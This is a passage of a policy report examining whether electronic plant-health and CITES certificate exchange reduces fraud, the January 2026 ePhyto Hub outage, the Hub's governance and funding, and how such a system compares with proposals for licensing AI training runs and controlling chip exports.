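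Uganda's evidence is better. Officials there said that fraud had been frequent and easy with paper certificates, and that ePhyto had virtually eliminated the ways to commit it. Their claim is believable because thieves in several countries had been stealing blank certificates, and an NPPO that issues everything through GeNS needs far fewer pre-printed forms.

Other evidence also suggests that forgery fell. Every NPPO that Pogorelsky interviewed had experienced some fraud, and all the respondents thought ePhyto had made it harder to commit. NPPO staff in developing countries mentioned better fraud detection more often than any other benefit, while traders talked mainly about time and money. Costa Rica, South Korea and Sri Lanka have also reported fewer counterfeit certificates, according to *Investing in trade digitalization* (Prykhodko, Ott and Koroleva, 2025), a study for the UN's Food and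 Agriculture Organization (FAO). Officials who handle certificates every day would probably notice a large change even if they kept no count. I would trust them that forgery fell, but the 75% figure is little more than a guess.

Other sources state the conclusion more firmly without adding much evidence. UNICC's *IPPC ePhyto Solution, Four Years In* (2022) had already described the risk of fraud as "greatly reduced", but gave no figures. Pogorelsky's own summary presents the reduction as a finding without mentioning that it rests on interviewees' estimates. The IPPC then listed reduced fraud among the evaluation's key findings, and the FAO study quotes Pogorelsky on this.

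Pogorelsky suggested that the STDF or its advisory committee on electronic certification might carry out a dedicated study of certificate fraud and the effects of ePhyto. He thought the study could also interest the authorities responsible for animal health and food safety. The recommended timeframe was two to five years, which ends in 2028, and no such study seems to have appeared so far.

The closest substitute is the FAO study by Prykhodko and colleagues, which compared the costs and benefits of ePhyto in Egypt, Serbia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan but left fraud out of its calculations. To their surprise, nobody they interviewed mentioned counterfeit certificates. However, they relied heavily on interviews with exporting companies, and an honest exporter may never hear that someone abroad has forged a certificate in the name of the exporter's country.

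### Counts of forged certificates

This has happened to Serbia, which prints its certificates at the institute that makes its banknotes, for US$0.85 each, more than four times what the other three countries pay. Yet Russia announced that it would restrict imports of Serbian apples because people elsewhere in Europe were forging Serbian certificates, according to Agronews' *Do sada 33 nevalidnih sertifikata* ("33 invalid certificates so far"). Serbia was already sending Russia a daily notice of the certificates it had issued and answering Russian queries about individual ones.

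These daily notices are a simple form of electronic exchange, and they let the importing country spot forgeries. But they also make the figure of 33 hard to interpret. Russia may have found 33 forgeries because forgery was increasing, or because it could now compare each certificate with Serbia's list.

A made-up example shows how misleading counts of detected forgeries can be. Suppose forgers present 1,000 false certificates a year and inspectors catch 5% of them. The importing country records 50 forgeries and lets 950 through. After it starts receiving certificates electronically, three-quarters of the forgers give up, and inspectors catch 90% of the remaining 250 forgeries. The country now records 225 forgeries, more than four times as many as before, although only 25 get through.

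| | Paper only | With exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgeries attempted | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share caught | 5% | 90% |
| Forgeries recorded | 50 | 225 |
| Forgeries that get through | 950 | 25 |

The official count has more than quadrupled, although attempted fraud has fallen by 75% and successful fraud by 97%. A count could also fall for a bad reason, such as inspectors trusting the new system so much that they stop checking paper documents closely.

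This slightly strengthens the case for ePhyto. If inspectors had better tools for finding forgeries and still found fewer, attempts probably fell. But this is evidence only if the inspectors remembered correctly.

Published border statistics do not show how much fraud electronic exchange has prevented. In 2024 the EU rejected more than 3,200 consignments of food, feed and related goods of non-animal origin. Food Safety News' *EU publishes annual report on food trade platform* gives chemical contamination as the main reason and also mentions fraudulent certificates, microbial contamination and poor hygiene. Many of the fraudulent certificates may concern food safety rather than plant health.

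The UK's figures are more detailed. Defra's *Interception of commodities due to non-compliance other than presence of harmful organism* covers 2022 and sorts consignments by exporting country and type of problem. British officials destroyed 71 consignments of seeds from the United States because they had no certificate. Another category, "inadequate or invalid" declarations, could include both forgeries and honest mistakes. To measure the effect of ePhyto, the UK would need to count proven forgeries separately, for several years before and after each country connected.

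### No fraudulent permits in Sri Lanka

There is even less evidence for CITES permits. Sri Lanka launched its electronic permitting system in February 2020. According to CITES, the country's Management Authority told a workshop that December that there had been no fraudulent permits since the launch, and credited the QR code, which makes permits easier to verify. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose system was five months old, reported a lower risk of false permits.

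The ten-month period was short and fell in the first year of the pandemic. Sri Lanka gave no number for earlier years, so fraudulent permits may already have been rare. A forged Sri Lankan export permit will be presented in another country, so the Sri Lankan authority will learn of it only if an official there becomes suspicious and asks, or scans the code and reports the result.

Sri Lanka was not yet exchanging permits with other governments, so if its system did prevent fraud, it did so through electronic issuing and QR codes. This is mildly encouraging for countries that cannot find a partner for full exchange, but it is not evidence about whether exchange prevents fraud.

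### Which frauds exchange can stop

The table shows which kinds of fraud exchange should prevent if the importing official receives the issuer's data and compares it with the document.

| Fraud | What the official sees | Does exchange stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged form | No matching record | Yes |
| Altered document | The original details | Yes |
| Reused permit | A valid record, unless somebody has recorded the first use | Only if use is recorded |
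| Stolen official login | A record that looks genuine | No, though the issuer may notice |
| Bribed or dishonest issuer | A genuine record | No |
| Real permit, falsely described goods | A genuine record with the false description | No, unless an inspection reveals it |

There is a strong case that electronic exchange prevents the use of forged and altered certificates. A forger who copies a certificate perfectly still has no way of putting it on the Hub. If somebody changes a real one, the official can scan the QR code on the printout and compare it with the electronic version. Forgery remains possible between countries that exchange ePhytos as long as they also accept paper, although Pogorelsky calls it "no longer possible". The data also has to arrive in usable form. In the year before March 2022, receiving countries' systems confirmed that they could read 92% of the Hub's messages, according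 to UNICC. For some of the others, officials may have had to rely on the printout.

Whether a trader can reuse a permit depends on checks at both export and import. The exporting country's CITES authority can close a permit only if someone reports that the goods have left, and the obvious time to report this is when Customs endorses the permit. But Customs does not endorse permits consistently. In a CITES study of 17 Parties, two accepted foreign export permits that nobody had endorsed, while at least one usually rejected them. Most detained the shipment and contacted the exporting country. If a trader avoids Customs at export and sends the goods to a country that accepts unendorsed permits, there is no record at the first border that the permit was used, and perhaps none at the second.

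A stolen login is more useful to a criminal than a stolen blank form, because a false certificate issued with it goes through the Hub like any other and the importing official has no reason to doubt it. None of the NPPOs that Pogorelsky interviewed thought ePhyto had eliminated this risk. In Samoa, at least one inspector had removed a saved electronic signature from GeNS for fear that somebody else would apply it, and had gone back to signing on paper. Unlike a certificate forged on a stolen form, however, one issued with a stolen login appears in the issuer's own records, so an alert official could find and withdraw it.

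Electronic exchange does not prevent fraud by the issuing authority. When gorillas were sent from Nigeria to a Malaysian zoo, the issuing authorities knew that the description "captive-bred" was false. The false description helped because CITES applies the looser Appendix II rules to Appendix I animals bred in captivity for commercial purposes. If the two countries had been using EPIX, Malaysian officials would have sent Nigeria the permit number and received a record listing the gorillas as "captive-bred". The permit would have passed the check, and the officials might have had even less reason to ask where the gorillas came from.

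The former head of Guinea's Management Authority sold pre-signed documents. Electronic exchange would have made them worthless, because the buyers could not have created matching records in the authority's database. But a serving head with a working login could have created the records and sold real permits instead. Exchange protects an honest authority from outsiders and former staff, but it gives little protection from the people currently in charge.

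Electronic systems can make corruption easier to investigate. The CITES Parties have asked one another to record everyone who requests, approves, issues or alters an electronic permit, and to keep those records for at least five years after the permit expires. The Congolese system also tracks export quotas, so an official who sells too many permits for one species may reach the limit. These safeguards are part of the national system and work even without electronic exchange. Their weakness is that the Management Authority keeps the records, and its head may be the person under investigation.

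Even an honest authority can certify falsely described goods if a trader deceives it. The head of Russia's agricultural regulator has questioned the "actual origin" of goods from Armenia, whose flower exports grew from 36 million to more than 100 million pieces in three years, according to Armenpress' *Russia raises scrutiny on Armenian goods*. This is only an allegation, and the growth may be real. But if some of the flowers did come from elsewhere, an electronic certificate would still list them as Armenian. Inspectors can at least use totals like these to decide which shipments to check more closely, and electronic exchange makes the totals easier to compile.

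The effect of electronic exchange therefore depends on which frauds are common. If exchange stops only forged and altered documents, these must make up at least 75% of fraud for it to reduce fraud by 75%. That is plausible for plant certificates, especially since the interviewees were probably thinking mainly of forgeries. It is less likely for CITES permits, where false claims of captive breeding appear to be common. A CITES exchange is therefore unlikely to match the ePhyto estimate, even if that estimate is correct.

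### Forgers who move to paper routes

The estimate also does not cover what the deterred forgers did next. Some may have stopped forging, but others may have switched to countries that still use paper.

Forgers seem willing to choose which country's certificates they forge. TASS reports that Russia's regulator has complained of produce shipped from the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Lithuania with forged certificates from Israel, Turkey and Chile. The regulator sent the European Commission copies of the certificates, with letters from plant-protection organizations confirming that they were false. It may have had political reasons to find fault with European produce, but the letters make this accusation more credible than most. If Turkey began to send its certificates electronically and Israel did not, a forger could print more Israeli ones instead.

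A forger may not even have to switch to a country outside the ePhyto system. Prykhodko and colleagues note that whether a shipment travels with a paper certificate or an ePhyto depends partly on the exporter's preference. In Uzbekistan, exporters obtain both, because their trucks cross countries that do not accept ePhytos. Inspectors are therefore used to seeing genuine paper certificates from connected countries, so a forged one will not look out of place.

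Most trade still used paper certificates when Pogorelsky did his interviews. By September 2023, ePhyto covered only 17% of the world's trade in plants and plant products. If fraud had been spread evenly across that trade, a 75% fall on the routes using ePhyto would have reduced the world total by about 13%, or by less if some forgers had moved to routes that still used paper. ePhyto's share has probably grown since, as use of the Hub has risen sharply. But the countries that join last, many of which are poor, may attract a growing share of the remaining forgers.

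Russia has tried to extend electronic exchange to its main suppliers of plant products, partly to stop sanctioned goods from entering disguised as something else, according to AK&M's *Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Pakistan, Moldova, Ecuador and Egypt also confirmed their interest* (2022). This would leave forgers fewer countries whose certificates they could fake. It would do less to stop smugglers who obtain real certificates for the wrong goods, and some forgers would presumably switch to that method.

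Countries can also protect their paper certificates without joining an exchange. IPPC's *PC on-line verification* (2025) describes Czech certificates with a watermark, fibres that show under ultraviolet light, and a QR code. Anyone can look up a certificate on a Czech government website and see the goods and their health status, but no commercial information. This check would expose an invented certificate, though perhaps not a changed quantity. According to INC, an international association for the nut and dried-fruit trade, South Africa has introduced a form with ultraviolet features, two barcodes and a QR code, and its ePhytos use the same certificate number as the form. If forgery of South African certificates falls, it will be hard to tell whether ePhyto or the new form was responsible.

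A proper study could deal with most of these problems. Countries joined the Hub at different times, so researchers could compare forgery on each route before and after it went electronic with forgery on routes that stayed on paper over the same period. A rise on the paper routes would suggest that forgers had moved to them. To avoid relying on what inspectors caught, an importing country could draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 old paper certificates and ask the issuing NPPOs whether they had issued them. This would give the baseline that Pogorelsky lacked, as long as the issuers still had their records, and it would require little more than some officials' time.

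## The January 2026 outage and who runs the Hub

In early January 2026 a security certificate for the ePhyto system expired before anyone renewed it. Some GeNS users lost access for about 33 hours, and a few countries connected through the Hub had trouble for weeks. The fullest account is *Examen de incidentes recientes de ePhyto* (2026), a two-page paper that the IPPC Secretariat prepared with the chair of the ePhyto steering group.

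### A missed renewal and an incomplete repair

UNICC, which runs both the Hub and GeNS, needed to renew the certificate. But its service partners had scheduled a change freeze, a period in which nobody may make significant changes to a system, to prevent accidents. The freeze delayed the renewal, and the certificate expired. The expiry date is written in the certificate, but the paper does not explain why nobody asked for an exception to the freeze.

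UNICC soon restored access for most GeNS users but left part of the configuration incomplete, which caused further interruptions for some countries that exchange certificates through the Hub. UNICC then fixed the remaining central faults, but some national systems needed separate repairs.

The incident paper describes an update that did not happen in time, followed by a repair that only partly worked. The IPPC told users in March that the disruption came "following a technical update", which sounds as if an update had gone wrong.

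The 33-hour figure therefore applies more to GeNS than to the Hub, and only some GeNS users were affected. Switzerland and the CITES Secretariat warned in 2018 that a hub's failure would cut off everyone. This failure did not cut off everyone, but one missed renewal at the centre disrupted several countries at once.

### Why an expired certificate breaks a connection

This certificate carries a trusted authority's signature, like the digital certificates that national systems use to identify themselves to the Hub. It links a web address to a public key and is valid only between set dates. When a Ugandan officer opens GeNS, the browser checks the signature, the address and the dates, and blocks the page or shows a warning if any check fails.

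The certificate's expiry doesn't weaken the key or stop the encryption from working, but the browser can't distinguish an operator who forgot to renew from an impostor with an old, stolen key. Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. An officer may be able to click past the warning, but a national system that connects to the Hub automatically will normally drop the connection.

Installing a new certificate should solve the problem for everyone. According to the incident paper, the fix took longer in some countries because their systems were configured differently, but the paper gives no details. Two common faults could explain the delay.

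One possible cause is a missing certificate. The authority that signs a website's certificate often relies on a second certificate from a better-known authority, and the server should send both. If it sends only the website's own, many browsers can find the second themselves, but the software in a national system often cannot. This would explain why GeNS users, who work in a browser, recovered before some of the countries connected through the Hub.

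A national system may also store a copy of the Hub's old certificate and refuse any other. This protects against impostors, but somebody in each country has to install the new certificate by hand. In a country with few technicians, that could easily take weeks.

### How trade continued

Little is known about the effect on trade. The IPPC paper does not name the affected countries or give the number of delayed certificates or shipments. At 300,000 certificates a month, the whole system carries about 14,000 in 33 hours. Since only some GeNS users lost access, the number held up was probably much smaller. The later problems could have affected more certificates if the countries concerned included a large exporter.

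Most of the affected goods probably travelled with paper copies, because many traders still print ePhytos as a back-up. But a printout helps only if an officer issued the certificate before the failure. An officer who couldn't log in to GeNS would have needed blank official forms, and an agency that issues everything electronically has less reason to keep them.

Countries that had given up paper were the most exposed to the outage. Ukraine switched entirely to ePhytos for its regulated exports to the EU on 1 November 2025, two months before the outage, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine to switch to electronic phytosanitary certificates for exports to the EU*. Ukrainian law allows a paper original only if the importing country's rules require one. It is unclear whether Ukraine had any trouble in January.

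The Hub normally deletes undelivered certificates after five days, so if an importing country could not connect for three weeks, exporting countries would have to resend many of them. According to the IPPC, the steering group discussed in February having the Hub notify countries when a certificate had gone uncollected for a day. These notices would also be an easy way to detect a broken connection.

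### The remedies

The Secretariat and UNICC agreed on four measures:

- UNICC will give the Secretariat at least two weeks' notice of technical work, except in emergencies, and countries will receive an announcement.
- If urgent work is needed during a change freeze to prevent an interruption, UNICC must make an exception, explain it and report it at once.
- The Secretariat and UNICC have divided up responsibility for detecting faults, passing them on and helping users.
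- Before any change that could affect connections, UNICC and the Secretariat will consider how national systems differ and give countries clear guidance.

The rule on freezes deals most directly with the cause of the outage, and the guidance should shorten the next repair. But none of the measures mentions automatic renewal or an alarm a month before a certificate expires, though UNICC may have added these anyway. The measures also don't give countries another way to exchange plant-health certificates when the central system is down. The IPPC's head raised this wider problem with the Bureau, a committee of seven regional representatives that guides the treaty's work between annual meetings. According to the IPPC's *Report of the CPM bureau meeting, 4-6 and 13 March 2026* (2026), he named two main risks, which were funding and the need to keep ePhyto running through technical failures.

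The Bureau noted that this was the first incident of its kind. Smaller faults are more common. UNICC intervened 22 times in 2025 to deal with incidents, according to an IPPC (2026) paper on managing changes to the system. The same paper sets the Hub and GeNS a target of 99.5% availability, or at most 44 hours of downtime a year, with no single outage longer than six hours. The January outage lasted more than five times the single-outage limit but used only three-quarters of the annual allowance. The Hub may also meet its annual target when one country cannot connect to it for three weeks, as long as the Hub itself is running.

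### Who decides what changes

UNICC operates the system under an arrangement with the IPPC Secretariat, which manages its work and approves announcements of new releases. Above them are the steering group, the Bureau, and the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures (CPM), the annual meeting of the treaty's 185 parties. In March 2026 the CPM adopted a procedure that divides changes into three types:

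| Type of change | Example | Who approves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | Correcting a software fault | The steering group |
| Improvement | An optional new feature | The steering group |
| Development | A change that countries must adapt their systems to | The CPM, after review by the steering group and the Bureau |

Most changes first go to a test version of the system for at least two weeks so that countries can try them. UNICC must be able to restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Security measures and repairs during an incident are approved in advance, so UNICC should be able to renew a security certificate without waiting for a committee, and a future delay would be hard to blame on the procedure.

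The parties also agreed to replace the steering group. It was supposed to have members from seven regions, but only those for Europe and North America appear on the attendance list for February 2026. The Bureau thought agreement on a replacement was very unlikely because views differed so much. It proposed a small body with no industry representatives and no technical expert except the Secretariat's own. After negotiating at the March meeting, the parties chose a body with a wider range of expertise, according to the IPPC's meeting report (2026).

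The IPPC's *Report of the CPM bureau virtual meeting, 28 and 29 April 2026* (2026) sets out the final terms for the ePhyto Governing Body. The body will have three to seven experts from national plant-health agencies, three to five other experts, up to two Bureau members, and one member of the committee that helps countries carry out the treaty. The members must collectively have experience of service agreements and of managing the risks of global IT systems. They will meet online at least every two months and try to decide by consensus, referring disagreements to the Bureau.

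The new body will mostly advise, despite its name. It can endorse smaller changes, but the CPM keeps control of major ones and of the funding model. Members must normally pay their own costs and work in English, which may discourage some poorer countries, though online meetings are cheap. The IPPC's *Call for ePhyto Governing Body (EGB)* (2026) invited nominations until 31 July for an initial five-year mandate. In May the IPPC expected the body to start work by the end of the year and the steering group to continue until then.

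Those who govern the Hub also decide who may see the certificates. In early 2026 an investment office of the FAO, which hosts the IPPC, wanted to forward copies of ePhytos to third parties to help traders get bank loans. A development bank was to fund the work. The Bureau objected that the IPPC's parties had ruled this out in 2025. At the March meeting, the parties added a sentence to the change procedure to make clear that only national plant-health agencies should give certificate data to third parties.

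### What it costs to run

ePhyto cost just over US$500,000 to run in 2022, and the forecast for 2025 was just over US$900,000. The IPPC now budgets US$1.263 million a year:

| Item | US$ a year |
| --- | --- |
| UNICC: the Hub | 180,000 |
| UNICC: GeNS | 283,000 |
| IPPC management and support | 250,000 |
| Help for countries adopting the system | 250,000 |
| Technical improvements | 300,000 |

The first three items are for maintenance and total US$713,000. At 300,000 certificates a month, the Hub costs about five US cents per certificate, and all maintenance together costs about 20 cents. GeNS costs more than the Hub although far fewer countries use it, so countries with their own systems are partly paying for countries without them.

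The parties took a long time to decide who should pay for the system. Three years after the project that built it ended, Pogorelsky found that they had largely put off decisions about long-term funding, and his most urgent recommendation was a financial plan. Some parties wanted the FAO to provide some or all of the money, according to the IPPC (2024). In 2024 the parties agreed that each country using the system should contribute annually, based on its income and number of exchanges.

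| Exchanges a year | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5,000 | 0 | 0 | US$8,000 | US$16,000 |
| 5,000-49,999 | 0 | US$10,900 | US$14,900 | US$22,900 |
| 50,000-149,999 | 0 | US$17,800 | US$21,800 | US$29,800 |
| 150,000 or more | 0 | US$31,600 | US$35,600 | US$43,600 |

Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries also pay nothing. The contributions are not legally binding, and the funding paper sets no penalty for countries that do not pay. Others have to cover any shortfall with extra contributions.

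### Who has paid

By November 2025, in the model's first year, about 22 of the 72 countries expected to contribute had done so, and the IPPC had received roughly half of its US$1.263 million target. Contributions reached US$850,181, or two-thirds of the target, by the end of the year, according to the IPPC's *Rapport financier du secrétariat de la CIPV pour 2025* (2026), but the parties were still using the earlier figure of roughly half in March 2026.

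All of the 22 countries except Mexico were high-income. (The financial report lists Mexico's payment as US$5,600, but the total adds up only if it was US$35,600, its full contribution.) Of the six countries with the most exchanges, the United States, the Netherlands and Mexico paid, while Kenya, India and Peru did not.

A few large payments inflated the total. The United States, listed jointly with the North American plant-protection organization, gave US$150,000, more than three times the highest fee. The European Commission added US$104,000 towards EU countries' fees. Australia gave US$94,458, but only a quarter of its pledge was for 2025, according to the IPPC (2025). Another quarter was for 2026, and the remaining half was extra.

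The ePhyto fund ended 2025 with US$1.69 million, enough for more than two years of maintenance. But its accounts show no spending on contracts that year, so UNICC's fee presumably came from another budget or had not yet been charged. If the fund still owed the fee, part of that balance was already committed.

By the March meeting, the IPPC (2026) had recorded payments or pledges for 2026 from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands. At the exchange rates in the document, these payments and pledges total about US$267,000, a little over a third of the annual maintenance cost. Part of Australia's money was an early payment for 2027. Argentina, which had not paid in 2025, pledged its expected contribution of US$21,800.

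### The contributions for 2027 and 2028

In March the parties kept the same fees for the next two years but updated the numbers of exchanges. The expected contributions add up to about US$1.67 million a year from 85 countries and territories, a third more than the full budget. The IPPC could pay for maintenance with only 43% of that. It seems to be allowing for many countries not to pay, although it also wants to build a reserve covering three years.

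Several African and Central American countries objected that the fees were relatively high for developing countries, according to Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' *第20回 国際植物防疫条約（IPPC）総会（CPM-20）の結果概要* (2026). The figures support them, especially for small states. The Marshall Islands would owe US$8,000 for 126 exchanges, or about US$63 each, while the United States would owe US$43,600 for almost 800,000, or about five cents each. Kenya would pay slightly more than France because it uses the system twice as much. A base fee makes sense for a service whose costs are mostly fixed, but US$63 per exchange could cancel most or all of the saving from going electronic.

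Non-payment is partly due to unwillingness, but some governments cannot easily pay a voluntary contribution without a formal agreement. The Bureau has discussed service-level agreements as a possible solution. These could also give countries a clearer claim on the service they are paying for.

Another suggestion at the March meeting was to transfer part of the fee that traders already pay for a certificate. At the current volume, about 35 US cents per certificate would cover the whole budget. Such a transfer seems fairer to small states and would spare governments an annual decision. But it would work only in countries that charge a fee and let the agency pass some of it on.

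According to the Japanese ministry, the parties will assess the first two years' results in 2027 and review the model in 2028. In February 2026 the steering group expected the available money to cover maintenance until 2027, so the money could run out before the parties agree on a new model.

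## What has been proposed for AI licences

As of early December 2026, no state or international body appears to license frontier training runs. A hub for AI licences would therefore have no documents to exchange yet, whereas governments were already issuing plant-health certificates on paper before the ePhyto Hub began exchanging them electronically. Governments do control the sale of AI chips, and in 2026 the United States began to control the release of some finished models.

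### Permission to release a model

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorize any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, and probably could not have done so alone. Just Security argues that the courts would block a compulsory system unless it was based on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

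Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce dropped the requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. In the meantime OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval of a broad launch.

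The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described this as de facto licensing in June, and the Center for American Progress later took the same view. I think they are right about releases. A company that has watched a competitor lose its customers worldwide for 18 days will hardly treat the next request as optional. But the government steps in when a model is nearly finished, and nothing in the order requires a developer to ask before training one. The details are hard to check, because the administration had still not published its framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so these are not two independent readings.)

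The Anthropic episode also shows that a licence condition about who the customer is works only if the company has already identified its customers.

Other governments have not gone further on training. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large models, but they do not have to wait for permission to train. According to the James Madison Institute, China's government can veto AI products and control what they tell users. These are again controls on release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists powers the country lacks, including controls on training, a legal right of access to models, and a power to stop a model. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national AI law less than three weeks later.

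### Who would issue a licence

The older proposals divide the work between governments and companies differently. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body should certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries AI chips. A cloud operator in Norway could then look up whether Canada's rules met the international standard, but it still would not know whether a particular Canadian licence was real.

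*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Lennart Heim and colleagues published a year later, proposes that cloud operators keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. It treats international coordination as essential, but it is mainly about what an operator can observe and does not explain how the operator would authenticate a foreign government's permission.

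The most detailed recent draft is a treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and aim to halt progress towards AI that could outthink and destroy humanity. Training runs that use fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP) would need no permission. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit about threefold. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

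Permission would therefore apply mostly to the runs in between, which are far smaller than today's frontier runs. It would work as follows:

1. The developer's government reports the run to the technical body in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the data center, check that the code uses only approved techniques.
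3. Each inspector approves the run in writing, and either can refuse.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model or order a pause. It approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes.

Under this draft, nobody has to authenticate a foreign licence, because the people who issue it are on site. This is a strong safeguard but expensive. By the draft's estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a 10²² FLOP run in about a week. If each chip rents for US$3 an hour, the run would cost about US$8,000, and two governments would have to approve it on site. They could station inspectors permanently at the largest data centers, since the treaty would require any cluster bigger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. At smaller sites, they would be tempted to approve runs remotely, and somebody would then have to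 check that the approval was genuine.

The draft's rules for moving chips look more like CITES. A government would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. For a transfer abroad, the sending and receiving countries would agree with the technical body on the route, the custody of the chips and their receipt.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from this draft and examines how to enforce its limits on research. It does not settle exactly who the inspectors would be. They might be a technical body staffed by some member countries, and the choice would affect both security and whether governments would accept the treaty.

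Everything in the MIRI draft depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two governments have talked more since then. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this was not in any written statement from the talks. Neither the September announcement nor the reported November agreement covers permission to train a model.

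### Export licences for chips and rented computing

The nearest thing to an AI licence in use is the American export licence for advanced chips, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For a long time, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in a third country. The IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the controls did not clearly cover computing rented through the cloud. The sponsors of a bill to close this gap went further, claiming in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) that BIS had no authority to require a licence for training on such chips.

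The House of Representatives took up the bill in January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. BIS's past advice supported the sponsors' view. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, which is one reason Mayer Brown considered the Anthropic order legally novel. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order's use of export law unprecedented.

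The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS attached the licence to the chips rather than to remote logins, presumably because its authority over chips is much less open to challenge.

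Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centers that are linked to work as one. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If the chips ran at full speed, a Chinese company could stay under the limit and still finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the largest the MIRI draft would allow, in about 15 days. A run 500 times larger, closer to the frontier, would take about 21 years. The threshold therefore seems a reasonable limit on frontier training, as long as the company cannot combine many separate sites.

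The rule also requires private companies, including data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, to identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. Operators that already serve the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

Licences for chips sold to China itself also require customer checks. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely. Licensing depends on ownership as well as location, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if the chips are going elsewhere.

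These checks identify the customer, but the licence does not specify a training run. A customer with permission to use 5,000 chips could train one large model, train 50 small ones, or serve chatbots to the public. The rule exempts shopping and social media recommendations. The United States both issues and enforces the licence, so the operator deals with a single government.

None of these arrangements explains how an operator in one country would check a licence from another country's government:

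| Arrangement | Who gives permission | For what | Who checks | Checking a foreign licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | An international body | A country's system of AI rules | The body, then trading partners | Covers countries, not single licences |
| *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024 | National regulators | Whatever national law requires | Cloud operators | Left to later international work |
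| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | US and Chinese inspectors | One medium-sized training run | The same inspectors | Unnecessary, since they are on site |
| US chip rule, 2026 | The US government | Supplying chips to a data center | Exporters and data centers | Unnecessary, since one state issues and enforces |

Like the 2023 proposal, however, the US rule could lead to trade pressure on other countries. Commerce plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Trager and colleagues would have based such pressure on the judgment of an international body.

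### A shipment and a training run

Suppose a Canadian developer has a licence for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rents 100,000 H100s from an operator in Norway. At half the chips' maximum speed, which is realistic, the run would take almost four months.

The 100 parrots in the earlier example arrive at an airport, where an officer can refuse to let them in. In a training run, the developer sends its code and data over the internet and later downloads the finished model the same way, without going through customs. The best substitute for a border check is for the operator to check the licence before giving the developer access to the chips. If the operator doesn't, no official will check it later.

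The parrots' flight takes about a day, so one check is usually enough. A licence for the Canadian run could be valid on the first day and withdrawn in the third month, and the operator would have to hear about it in time to stop the run. The developer might also change its plans, for example by adding data or restarting after a failure. CITES permits do not have to allow for such changes, because the shipment stays the same in transit.

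Quantity is easier to check for a training run than for wildlife. The operator knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, because it charges for them, whereas a customs officer may have a less reliable count of the live birds in a crate. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in the period, so the operator can be sure that the developer did not use ten times its allowance on those chips.

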